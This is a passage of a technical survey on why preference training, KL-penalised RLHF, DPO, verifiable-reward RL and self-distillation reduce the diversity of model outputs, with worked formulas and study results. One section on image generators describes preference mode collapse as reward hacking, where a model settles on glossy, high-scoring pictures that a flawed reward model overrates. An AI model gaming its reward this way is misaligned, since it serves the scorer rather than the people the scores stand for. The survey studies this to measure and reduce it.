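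Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's outputs, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to the "mode-seeking" behaviour of reverse KL, and proposes using an approximation of forward KL to match a target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to represent several modes. A flexible model can match a varied target in either direction, so the shape of the target matters more. They also show that putting forward KL into the usual objective changes the target to β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one.

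This formula also keeps equally rewarded outputs in their reference proportions, so 94/6 stays 94/6. But when rewards are unequal, the direction of the KL divergence can matter a good deal. With a 60% preference and equal reference probabilities, the forward version gives 89/11 at β = 0.1, compared with 98/2 for the reverse version. At β = 0.01, the forward version leaves style Y about 1.2% of the probability, while the reverse version leaves it less than one part in 10¹⁷. The same β doesn't represent the same strength in both objectives, so these figures don't prove that forward KL is better.

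GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, selects the outputs whose rewards are above a threshold and uses the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every other selected output gets the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of the ratio between the anchor's reference probability and its own. With β = 0.1, a selected picture of a woman with reference probability 6% would get a reward 0.275 higher than an anchor with probability 94%, exactly enough to make the two equally likely. The method doesn't require measuring diversity, but someone has to decide that all outputs above the threshold should be equally common, because the preference labels don't include that judgement. It also equalises individual outputs rather than groups, so if more distinct pictures of men than of women pass the threshold, men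 will still be more common.

### When the model cannot reach the optimum

The calculations so far assume that the model can represent the optimal distribution. Dymetman argues that when it can't, a small β causes another kind of collapse. He studies binary rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In theory, these rewards don't reduce variety among correct answers, because as β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of the correct ones unchanged.

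He illustrates the problem with five possible answers, three of them correct. The reference model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so the ideal target gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the model can't reach this target and can only learn one of two approximations. The first is correct 93% of the time and divides its correct answers in the ideal proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time, but gives the third answer 88% of the time. It follows from his numbers that the objective favours the second whenever β is below about 0.064, even though it is only five percentage points more accurate and its Simpson index is 0.22, against 0.68 for the first.

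This explains how a model can lose variety even when all its good outputs earn the same reward, which the formula for the optimum alone can't show. The same could happen in preference training when many outputs tie for the highest reward. It is less clear how much this reduces variety in practice, because Dymetman chose the two approximations by hand, and a large language model can represent far more. Removing the penalty wouldn't help, because varying the correct answers doesn't raise the average reward.

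### A taste for typical text

So far the labels have been neutral between equally good outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters are not neutral, because people tend to like familiar and predictable text. They model this typicality bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is the output's real usefulness. The reference probability π₀ stands in for typicality, and α (unrelated to the entropy coefficient above) measures the strength of the bias. With this reward, the optimum is proportional to

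π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally useful outputs, training now raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, so common outputs become more common. If the men and the women in the earlier example each count as a single output, an α of only 0.05 turns 94/6 into about 98/2 at β = 0.1. Raters with this bias would choose the man only 53% of the time. Even a slight typicality bias in the labels is enough to shift the distribution, because majority amplification at small β increases its effect.

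Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the responses that were more probable under a base model also got higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

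The sign of α is more convincing than its size. Two correct answers may not be equally useful, because one may be clearer, and clearer writing may also be more probable. The estimates also use log-likelihoods per token, while the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole output. If α was estimated from an average over tokens, it has to be divided by the number of tokens in the output before it goes into the formula. For a 200-token answer, this reduces α from 0.57 to about 0.003, and the exponent at β = 0.1 is 1.03. Without the division, the exponent would be 6.7, which would greatly exaggerate the effect.

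*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more labels would not remove the bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include it. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, has no built-in tendency towards collapse. The fine-tuned model's outputs can be too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the dataset.

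Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt without retraining the model. They ask for several responses with a probability for each, and report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as when they ask for one response at a time. This suggests that much variety survives training. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking only for a list of answers worked about as well. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for a list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. The prompt's success is therefore weak evidence that typicality bias caused the collapse, since a list prompt might reveal hidden variety whatever the cause.

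### Every output keeps some probability

One objection to all these diagnoses is that a KL penalty makes collapse impossible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues in a corollary that the optimal model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The exponential factor multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a positive number, so if the reference model assigns some probability to every output, the optimal model does too.

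The mathematics is correct, but positive probability is a very weak guarantee of mode coverage, which depends on how often each mode appears in practice. With an 80% preference at β = 0.1, the minority output has a probability of about one in a million, and a user would have to draw roughly 727,000 outputs for an even chance of seeing it. With the 60% preference at the same β, a user who draws 20 outputs has only a 29% chance of seeing style Y.

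The guarantee doesn't distinguish a KL-trained model from others either. As Dymetman notes, standard language models that generate one token at a time typically give every possible text a positive probability. This holds even for a model that was trained without a KL penalty and nearly always gives the same answer.

### Reading labels as desired frequencies

The analysis so far treats a preference as evidence that one output is better. Suppose instead that raters choose each output in proportion to how often they want it to appear. A rater who wants three fantasy stories for every romance would then pick the fantasy story in 75% of comparisons between the two. If p(a) and p(b) are the desired frequencies, the chance of picking a over b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward equal to the logarithm of the desired frequency, up to a constant.

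Pairwise labels determine a complete target distribution if the odds that one output beats another are read as the desired ratio of their frequencies. If fantasy beats romance 75% of the time, the desired ratio is 3 to 1. If romance beats crime two-thirds of the time, that ratio is 2 to 1. The three genres must then appear in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. Raters don't need to compare every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the outputs. Comparing fantasy with crime directly would test the assumption, because fantasy should win 86% of the time. If it doesn't, no single set of frequencies fits the labels. Raters who want ten stories equally often will split evenly on every pair, so the target distribution will correctly give each story a 10% share.

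Ordinary RLHF doesn't reach this target. At β = 1 it multiplies the desired frequencies by the reference probabilities, so a request for equal numbers of men and women still gives 94/6. At a smaller β it also exaggerates the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this failure preference collapse, and propose preference matching as the alternative. The basic idea is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1:

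maximise E[r(x, y)] + H(π)

The optimum is exp(r(x, y)) divided by its sum over all outputs y. When the reward is the logarithm of the desired frequency, the optimum equals that frequency. The reference model no longer affects the result, so a 94/6 split becomes 50/50 if the labels imply equal frequencies.

In open-ended text, the reference model makes grammatical sentences likely before any rater has seen them. If it is removed, nonsense strings could hold most of the total probability even with a low reward for each, because there are so many of them. The basic method therefore suits a short list of answers better than the set of all possible stories. Xiao and colleagues also develop a conditional version for language models. Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 compromises by matching the raters' proportions while keeping some weight on the reference model.

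One can also sample from the target without fitting a reward. A rater chooses between any starting output and another proposed at random. The winner is then compared with a new random proposal, and the process repeats. If X and Y are the only outputs and raters pick X 60% of the time, the process spends 60% of its time at X in the long run. With more outputs, it visits each in proportion to its frequency in the target. This is Barker's rule, a relative of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* constructs a Markov chain (a random process in which each step depends only on the current state) with the same long-run behaviour, and uses it to draw exact samples from the target.

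The result also depends on where the proposals come from. If they come from the reference model instead of a uniform draw, the process visits each output in proportion to its desired frequency times its reference probability, which is the RLHF optimum at β = 1. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) builds a related method on draws from the reference model. From the current output x, its chain moves to y with probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) is how strongly people prefer y to x. When U is the reward of y minus the reward of x, the reward of x cancels, and one step gives the RLHF optimum at β = 1. If raters are indifferent, the split again stays at 94/6. Sampling from preferences avoids the amplification caused by a small β, but it doesn't remove the reference model's imbalance unless the proposals correct for it.

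### What a 60% preference would have to mean

Preference matching gives raters what they want only if an output's share of the votes reflects how often they want the model to produce it. But raters are usually asked only which output is better. The same 60/40 vote could come from raters who each want a 60/40 mix, from a population in which 60% always want X and 40% always want Y, or from careless raters judging a pair in which X is slightly better.

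The two cases call for different models, though. If X is simply better and the other votes are mistakes, the model should always produce X. If the population is divided, matching the vote gives each side its share of the outputs, but it doesn't please the most people. A 60/40 model matches a random user's taste 52% of the time (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40), while a model that always writes in X matches it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues value proportional output because it represents minority views. That is a reasonable aim for a question about inequality, but it differs from giving each user the answer they prefer, and the labels don't show which aim the developer should pursue.

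Some methods give the labels a different meaning. *Score-Based Density Estimation* (2025) recovers a full probability distribution from comparisons, but each label marks which of two points has the higher probability density. Such labels are natural when the aim is to learn an expert's beliefs about an unknown quantity. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) treats the preferred responses as samples from the target distribution. Suppose the pairs come from a model that writes in styles X and Y equally often, and raters prefer X to Y 60% of the time. Half the pairs contain two texts in the same style, so only 55% of all winners are in style X. The same labels therefore give a target of 55/45 under this second method, 60/40 under preference matching, and 98/2 under RLHF at β = 0.1.

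### Mixed outputs from cyclic preferences

Training for a Nash equilibrium instead of the highest average reward can also produce a mixture. As the previous section explained, a unique mixture of three outputs requires a cycle of majority preferences. The shares in that mixture also don't measure how often people want each output. Suppose that 55% of people prefer a formal answer to a funny one, 60% prefer a funny answer to a poetic one, and 65% prefer a poetic answer to a formal one. In equilibrium, the model gives formal answers 33% of the time, funny ones 50% and poetic ones 17%. Funny answers appear three times as often as poetic ones, even though each wins an average of 52.5% of its comparisons with the other two styles. This happens because each style's share increases with the margin between the other two, and the widest margin is between poetic and formal.

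Nobody in this population needs to want variety, since each person may be happy to see the same favourite every time. If the preferences don't form a cycle, the equilibrium can be narrower than the result of ordinary RLHF. For example, if 51% of people prefer one of two equally likely styles, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always uses that style, while RLHF at β = 1 keeps a nearly even mix.

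*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms cycles, and uses both in training. Its language-model tests measure the quality of the preference signal and the efficiency of training, not variety. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part is small, their Markov chain and Nash learning with a KL penalty agree, to a first approximation, around an RLHF solution. Game-theoretic training then depends on the reference model and the strength of the penalty in much the same way as RLHF.

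## Diversity measured before and after preference training

The formulas in the previous section describe where preference training would end if it reached its optimum. Measuring what it does in practice requires copies of one model from successive stages of training. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, released such copies. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of them, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, stories, mathematics and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. Each copy generated 16 outputs per prompt, all at the same sampling temperature.

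This line of work starts with Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), who found in *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* that models trained with RLHF produced less varied text than models trained only to imitate good answers. The text was less varied both across several answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Their comparison begins after the imitation stage, so it can't measure how much variety imitation had already removed. The Olmo study begins with the base model, before either stage.

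Its main measure is semantic diversity. A separate small model turns each output into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is

D = 1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of outputs)

where eᵢ is the vector for output i. D is 0 when all the outputs mean the same thing and close to 1 when they are unrelated. Sixteen outputs give 120 pairs. If the cosine were 1 for two outputs in the same category and 0 otherwise, D would estimate the Simpson index. Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi Score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs, here between 1 and 16.

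### Which stage loses the most

Olmo 3 has two main training paths. The Think models first learn to imitate about 2.3 million step-by-step solutions written by two other AI models. They then go through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct models start from the Think models after the imitation stage. They learn to imitate another 2.2 million examples, which come from more sources and omit the written reasoning, and then go through their own DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

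The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity was left after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Path | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think models lost 62% of the base model's diversity before training on any preference pairs, and the two later stages together left the total loss unchanged. The difference in diversity between the base model and the finished Think model therefore cannot be attributed to preference labels. For Instruct, DPO accounts for about a third of the loss, or 23 of 66 percentage points.

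The averages combine tasks with very different results. When Instruct models summarised news articles, semantic diversity was 0.279 in the base model, 0.223 after imitation and 0.075 after DPO, so DPO caused most of the loss. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, the scores were 0.408, 0.141 and 0.096, so imitation caused most of the loss. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics questions, DPO instead raised Instruct's score from 0.105 to 0.141, and the reinforcement learning that followed cut it to 0.078.

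Think had little variety left for DPO to remove, so DPO's small effect there doesn't show that preference training is harmless. DPO removed about 11% of the remaining variety from Think and 37% from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's outputs have already narrowed, the winner and the loser in each pair both resemble its usual answer, so the pair produces only a small update. When outputs still vary, there are more unusual ones for DPO to make less likely. If so, a stage's measured effect depends on the training that came before it, and DPO might have removed much more variety if it had come first.

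Imitation does not always narrow a model. The Instruct models started from the 38% left by Think's imitation stage, and their second round of imitation raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues' explanation is that imitation pulls a model towards the range of its examples, which is narrow when they come from two related teachers and wider when they come from many sources. But the second dataset also differed in other ways, such as the missing reasoning and the added examples of calling software functions. Their conclusion that the composition of the data determines the collapse is therefore stronger than this comparison can support.

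The two paths still ended at nearly the same level, 38% and 34%. Broader training data delayed the loss without preventing it. According to the paper, changing the data may not be enough, and lasting variety probably requires a different training objective.

RL-Zero appears to be an exception to this decline, since it kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Part of that diversity may have survived because the training changed the model so little. On GSM8K, RL-Zero models answered 50–61% of questions correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

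In story writing, the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet an AI judge comparing pairs of stories preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. As expected from the earlier sections, the win rate reflected the quality of the stories but not how much they resembled each other.

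Measures of word variety can also miss a loss of diversity in meaning. For the same story prompts, a measure of how many different word sequences appear in the outputs rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, the finished model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning before answering makes answers more alike. They suppressed the written reasoning in the Think models and concluded that variety did not return, so the loss must lie in what the models had learned. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles, where the base model scored 0.279. The quality of the news summaries also fell sharply, so some of the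 recovered variety may just be bad summaries.

### Variety among good answers

A base model's outputs vary partly because many of them are wrong, so removing wrong answers reduces raw diversity without doing harm. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 outputs and once for only the correct ones. Any drop in diversity among the correct outputs is real narrowing.

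The share of the drop that was real narrowing depended heavily on the task: 83% on a test of following precise formatting instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems, and less than 10% for another, HumanEval. These shares may understate the loss. Measuring variety among correct outputs requires at least two of them, which a weak base model produces mainly on easier problems, and according to the paper, easy problems tend to have one dominant method. Unless the averages cover only problems that both models solve at least twice, they compare the base model on mainly easy problems with the finished model on a harder mix.

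The narrowing reduces how much accuracy improves when a model draws several answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but a gap also appeared on algebra problems, where an RL-Zero model and the Think model without written reasoning both answered about 49% correctly. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

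Some researchers argue that raw diversity is the wrong thing to measure. *Evaluating the diversity and quality of LLM generated content* (Shypula et al., 2025) counts variety only among high-quality outputs. Karouzos and colleagues summarise its result as showing that preference-tuned models are more diverse by that standard. This seems to contradict the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3, but both findings can be true because "diversity among good outputs" can mean two things.

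d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, set out the difference. Let P be the chance that an output is correct, and let q_c be the share of correct outputs that use method c. One measure is the expected number of different correct methods in K draws:

Σ [1 − (1 − P · q_c)^K], summed over methods c

The other measure is the Simpson index of the correct outputs alone. Unlike the first, it doesn't rise just because the model is right more often.

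Suppose a base model answers correctly 30% of the time and uses four methods equally often. After training, it is correct 90% of the time, but 90% of its correct answers use one method and the rest use a second. The Simpson index of the correct outputs falls from 0.75 to 0.18. But a user who draws two outputs sees more distinct correct methods on average than before (1.14 instead of 0.58), while a user who draws 16 sees fewer (1.78 instead of 2.85). So training can increase the variety of correct answers for people who draw a few outputs and reduce it for people who draw many.

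The expected number of good ideas is the relevant measure for somebody who wants a few usable ones. But improved accuracy can hide the loss in that measure if the model has stopped producing some valid answers after training, so detecting the loss requires the Simpson index.

### The same labels with different algorithms

In a second study from the same group, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked more closely at the preference stage. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, then tuned it on about 92,000 human comparisons of such summaries. They tested it on a different kind of text, news articles, with 500 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt.

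They applied DPO and four other preference methods to the same comparisons. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. GRPO, a related algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. KTO splits each pair into a desirable and an undesirable output and learns from these separate labels. ORPO combines imitation of the preferred output with a preference term and needs no reference model.

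The table gives semantic diversity on news articles. Each row starts from a model trained to imitate a different set of summaries. The first three rows use the human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and the last uses artificial preferences for news summaries.

| Summaries imitated | Imitation only | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
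| Reddit and news | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| News, written by an AI teacher | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

In the first row, every method reduced semantic diversity, but the size of the loss varied widely. All the methods used labels from the same human picks, so the labels alone can't explain why PPO ended at 0.21 and KTO at 0.41. Similar gains in summary quality also came with different losses of diversity. On news articles, PPO, GRPO and DPO all raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 36% after imitation alone to 58–60%, but GRPO kept much more diversity than the other two.

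KTO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was less than a tenth of DPO's, so its result may not mean that separate labels reduce diversity less than pairs do. KTO did still change the model, raising the win rate on news articles from 36% to 51%. Giving KTO and DPO the same training budget, or stopping both at the same win rate, would test the labels more fairly.

In the third row, where the model had imitated only news summaries, none of the methods changed diversity by more than 0.01. For DPO, the win rates suggest that the training had little effect of any kind, rather than that imitating news summaries protects a model from preference training. DPO raised this model's win rate on Reddit posts only from 66% to 68%. After imitation of Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate from 60% to 90%, and diversity fell from 0.46 to 0.24. After imitation of both kinds, it raised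 the win rate from 62% to 88%, and diversity fell from 0.31 to 0.21.

The largest loss of diversity in the table occurred without preference training. For the last row, the smaller model learned to imitate a larger Llama model's summaries of the news articles. The smaller model's semantic diversity was 0.07, yet it won 83% of its comparisons with human summaries. DPO on the artificial preferences then left diversity at 0.07. The resulting model used one template for articles on unrelated topics, beginning with "The article discusses" and going on to what the author argues or describes. That pattern appeared in about 10% of its summaries, close to the larger model's rate, and in about 0.2% of the human ones. An AI judge that reads one summary at a time can't detect this repetition across summaries.

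PPO and GRPO then raised diversity in this row to 0.22 and 0.25, so preference training doesn't always make a model less varied. Diversity rose even though their reward model was trained on artificial pairs that ranked the teacher's summary above the human one, and so favoured the style that had already become dominant. This may be because these two methods train on the model's own outputs, while the other three keep training on the teacher's texts.

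Logical diversity mostly stayed the same. For this measure, a separate model judges whether one output implies or contradicts another. A score near 0 means the outputs imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and a higher score means contradictions outweigh agreement. In the Reddit row, imitation alone scored 1.08, and PPO, GRPO and KTO scored 1.07 or 1.08. ORPO fell to 1.01 and DPO to 0.95. Two accurate summaries of the same article shouldn't contradict each other, so DPO's lower score may well be an improvement. PPO's summaries, by contrast, became much more similar in meaning without contradicting each other any less.

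### Preference mode collapse in image models

The narrowing is visible in image models. After training with a reward model, they may give pictures for very different prompts the same glossy finish, the same kind of face or too much light. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) calls this preference mode collapse and defines it as a form of reward hacking in which a model settles on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs at the expense of variety.

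They blame the reward model more than the people whose preferences it learned from. In one of their examples, the prompt is for a minimalist picture, and the generator returns an oily, overworked one. A person gives the picture a low score, but HPS-v2.1, a widely used reward model trained on human preference data, gives it a high one. More labels for the same generator would help only if they corrected the reward model's mistake. An accurate reward model would remove this cause of collapse, but not the amplification of majority tastes described in the previous section.

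To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- **Identity** concerns the people in the pictures, and the score measures how much they differ from one another.
- **Style** concerns artistic styles, and the score measures how many of them the model covers.
- **Layout** concerns the arrangement of objects, and the score measures how widely their positions spread.
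- **Tone** concerns photographic qualities such as brightness, and the score measures how much they vary.

Each prompt specifies an attribute, such as a particular style, so the benchmark tests whether a model can still produce different things when asked. A model that turns every style into the same glossy picture has lost that ability. But the benchmark doesn't measure the diversity of outputs for a single prompt. A generator could follow all 3,200 instructions and still draw a man nearly every time the prompt is only "a software engineer". The identity score wouldn't necessarily reveal this imbalance either, because a hundred very different faces can all belong to men.

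Their remedy, D²-Align, changes the reward. HPS-v2.1 turns the picture and the prompt into vectors and scores how closely the two align. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of glossy pictures, which brought it closer to human judgment. Instead of searching for such words by hand, they learn a vector b that shifts the prompt's vector e in a useful direction. They calculate

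e₊ = normalise(e + b) and e₋ = normalise(e − b)

and then replace e with

ẽ = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

where ω is greater than 1, so that the result goes past e₊. In the first stage of training, the generator stays fixed, and b is adjusted to give the generator's pictures the highest possible score. In the second stage, b stays fixed, and the generator learns from the corrected reward.

Chen and colleagues report that this improved both preference scores and diversity over earlier methods, with consistent results in human evaluations. One reason may be that the first stage raises the score of pictures the generator already makes, so training pushes it less towards a single glossy style. The corrected reward still scores one picture at a time, so it can remove a bias towards gloss but can't reward variety itself. A later section gives measurements of SDXL before and after DPO.

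### Collapse without preference labels

If pairwise labels were the main cause of collapse, models trained without them should keep their variety. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can test this because it doesn't use raters' preferences. Instead, a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward.

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose, with five kinds of problem that have many valid solutions. In one, the model has to colour a graph so that connected points have different colours. The checking program also identifies which solution the model has found, so two different wordings of one solution don't count as variety. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each kind of problem, repeating every run five times. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the Simpson index of the correct answers fell. Before training, the model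 solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, that number fell to as few as 22.

Equal rewards don't require this loss, because at the optimum under a KL penalty, correct answers keep their original proportions, as the previous section showed. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to the training process. A model can only learn from answers it produces. If it draws 16 answers to a problem and 10% of its correct ones use a rare method, that method will be absent at least 18% of the time, even if every answer is correct. If the share falls to 1%, it will be absent at least 85% of the time. Each time it is absent, training makes the common method more likely and the rare one less likely to appear in the next round.

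Their remedy supports this explanation. They store one example of each correct solution the model has found and train the model equally on all of them, however rarely it now produces each one. This raised both accuracy and the variety of correct answers without changing the reward.

The finding is hard to reconcile with Olmo's RL-Zero models, which kept 93% of their diversity under verifiable rewards. Some of the gap probably comes from how diversity was measured. The Olmo figure covers all outputs, right and wrong, on many tasks that a given model had not trained for, while the other study counts only correct solutions to the kind of problem used in training. Measures of semantic diversity may also miss differences that the checking program detects, since two valid colourings of a graph are almost identical as text. Verifiable rewards can clearly cause collapse, but it is less certain how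 much they cause in a general-purpose model.

Self-distillation is another way to remove preference labels. In one version, the same model is both teacher and student. The student answers a question, and the teacher, which is given a correct answer, indicates which words it would be likely to produce at each step. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on science questions, using pass@1, the average accuracy of one answer, and pass@16, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16.

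| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO with one answer per question and worse with 16, because its extra answers repeated the first one more often. This result doesn't show how much variety either method removed, since neither is compared with the starting model. Other measures can miss the difference between the two methods. On the same questions, the self-distilled models spread probability more evenly across possible next words than the GRPO models did, which many researchers would take as a sign of greater variety.

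Here the optimum itself favours common answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the ideal student multiplies each answer's original probability by

exp(E[i] / (1 + β))

where i is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer becomes once the teacher has seen a correct example, E averages over possible examples, and β is the weight of a KL penalty. An answer that resembles the usual example gets a larger boost. Suppose that two correct methods start at 75% and 25%, and that E[i] is 1 higher for the common one. Without a penalty, the split becomes about 89/11. With β = 1, it is still 83/17. Under GRPO's equal rewards, the optimal split would stay at 75/25.

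Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested whether showing the teacher more varied examples would make the students' answers more varied, using a task in which the model had to find one of several valid routes through a graph. The students still learned to use few kinds of route, however varied the examples were.

### What changes between two stages

These results weaken the case that preference labels reduce diversity, but they don't rule it out. A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of everything that changed between two checkpoints. Besides labels, a preference stage adds the labelled texts, a training algorithm, a learning rate and a number of training steps, any of which can change diversity. The Olmo comparison changes the data but keeps the same sequence of methods, and the Reddit row changes the algorithm but keeps the same human picks, so neither isolates the effect of the labels.

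In principle, a developer could easily test this by running DPO twice from the same checkpoint with the same pairs and settings, using the raters' picks in one run and random picks in the other. Random picks contain no preference, so any variety lost in the second run would come from the training process, and the difference between the two runs would come from the labels. The result would apply only to that checkpoint, because a model whose outputs had already become less varied, like Think, would have little variety left to lose in either run.

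## How well people judge the diversity of sets

Comparing two groups of outputs instead of two single outputs lets raters express a preference for variety, but only if they can tell which group is more varied. This was assumed in the earlier example with two stories per model. When each side has eight pictures that differ in colour, material, background and style, raters may overlook differences or disagree about which ones matter.

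*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested how well people judge the diversity of image sets before using such judgments to rank five image generators. Raters saw two sets side by side and chose one of four answers: left more diverse, right more diverse, equally diverse, or unable to answer.

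### A test with known answers

To measure accuracy, the researchers built a "golden set" of image sets for which they already knew the right answer. They used ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as flower and colour, container and material, or animal and background. For each pair, the image generator Imagen 3 produced three sets of eight pictures. For flower and colour, these were roses in eight colours, eight kinds of flower, all red, and eight kinds of flower, each a different colour.

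If the question is about colour, the roses are more diverse than the red flowers, and so are the mixed flowers. The roses and the mixed flowers are equally diverse, because both sets show eight colours. (The paper describes the tie as one between the red and the mixed flowers, but this contradicts its previous sentence and is presumably a slip.)

When the question named only the concept, raters were right 30.0% of the time for sets of four pictures and 26.7% of the time for sets of eight. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight. When raters first counted the different values of the attribute they saw in each set, such as colours, accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%.

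Albuquerque and colleagues describe accuracy as chance level when no attribute is named, and conclude that a diversity test has to specify the attribute. That advice is sound, but the low scores don't prove that raters were guessing. A careful rater might take "more diverse" to mean more varied in every respect. This rater would correctly pick the mixed flowers over the red ones. The rater would also pick the mixed flowers over the roses, because they vary in kind as well as colour, but the answer key lists this pair as a tie. The roses vary only in colour and the red flowers only in kind, so the rater may well call them equal, which is also marked wrong. If the three comparisons were equally common, this rater would score 33%. Raters may therefore have seen the differences but judged overall variety instead of the attribute the researchers had in mind.

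### Why eight pictures are harder than four

Even when the attribute was named, accuracy was 29 percentage points lower for sets of eight than for sets of four. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but the most obvious of several likely reasons is that larger sets require more comparisons. Four pictures form 6 pairs that might match, while eight form 28, and the rater has to keep track of two sets at once.

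Larger sets also contain more values that are hard to tell apart. The eight container materials include both porcelain and ceramic, and both metal and stainless steel. A set that shows all eight always includes porcelain and ceramic, whereas four materials picked at random include both only 21% of the time. Ties are also easy to misjudge. If one set shows eight colours and the other shows one, a rater can miscount by two or three and still give the right answer, but if both show eight, missing a single colour on one side turns a tie into a win. A larger set offers more chances to miss one.

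Counting recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though it doesn't make ceramic easier to tell apart from porcelain. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in keeping track of the pictures. The golden set has only ten concept–attribute pairs, so the exact percentages could change with other concepts.

Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which was based on the prompts rather than the pictures. The key labelled one set of chairs as diverse, but every rater counted only three or four distinct kinds. The researchers looked again and found that the chairs did look alike, even though the prompts had asked for different materials.

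### From judgments to a ranking

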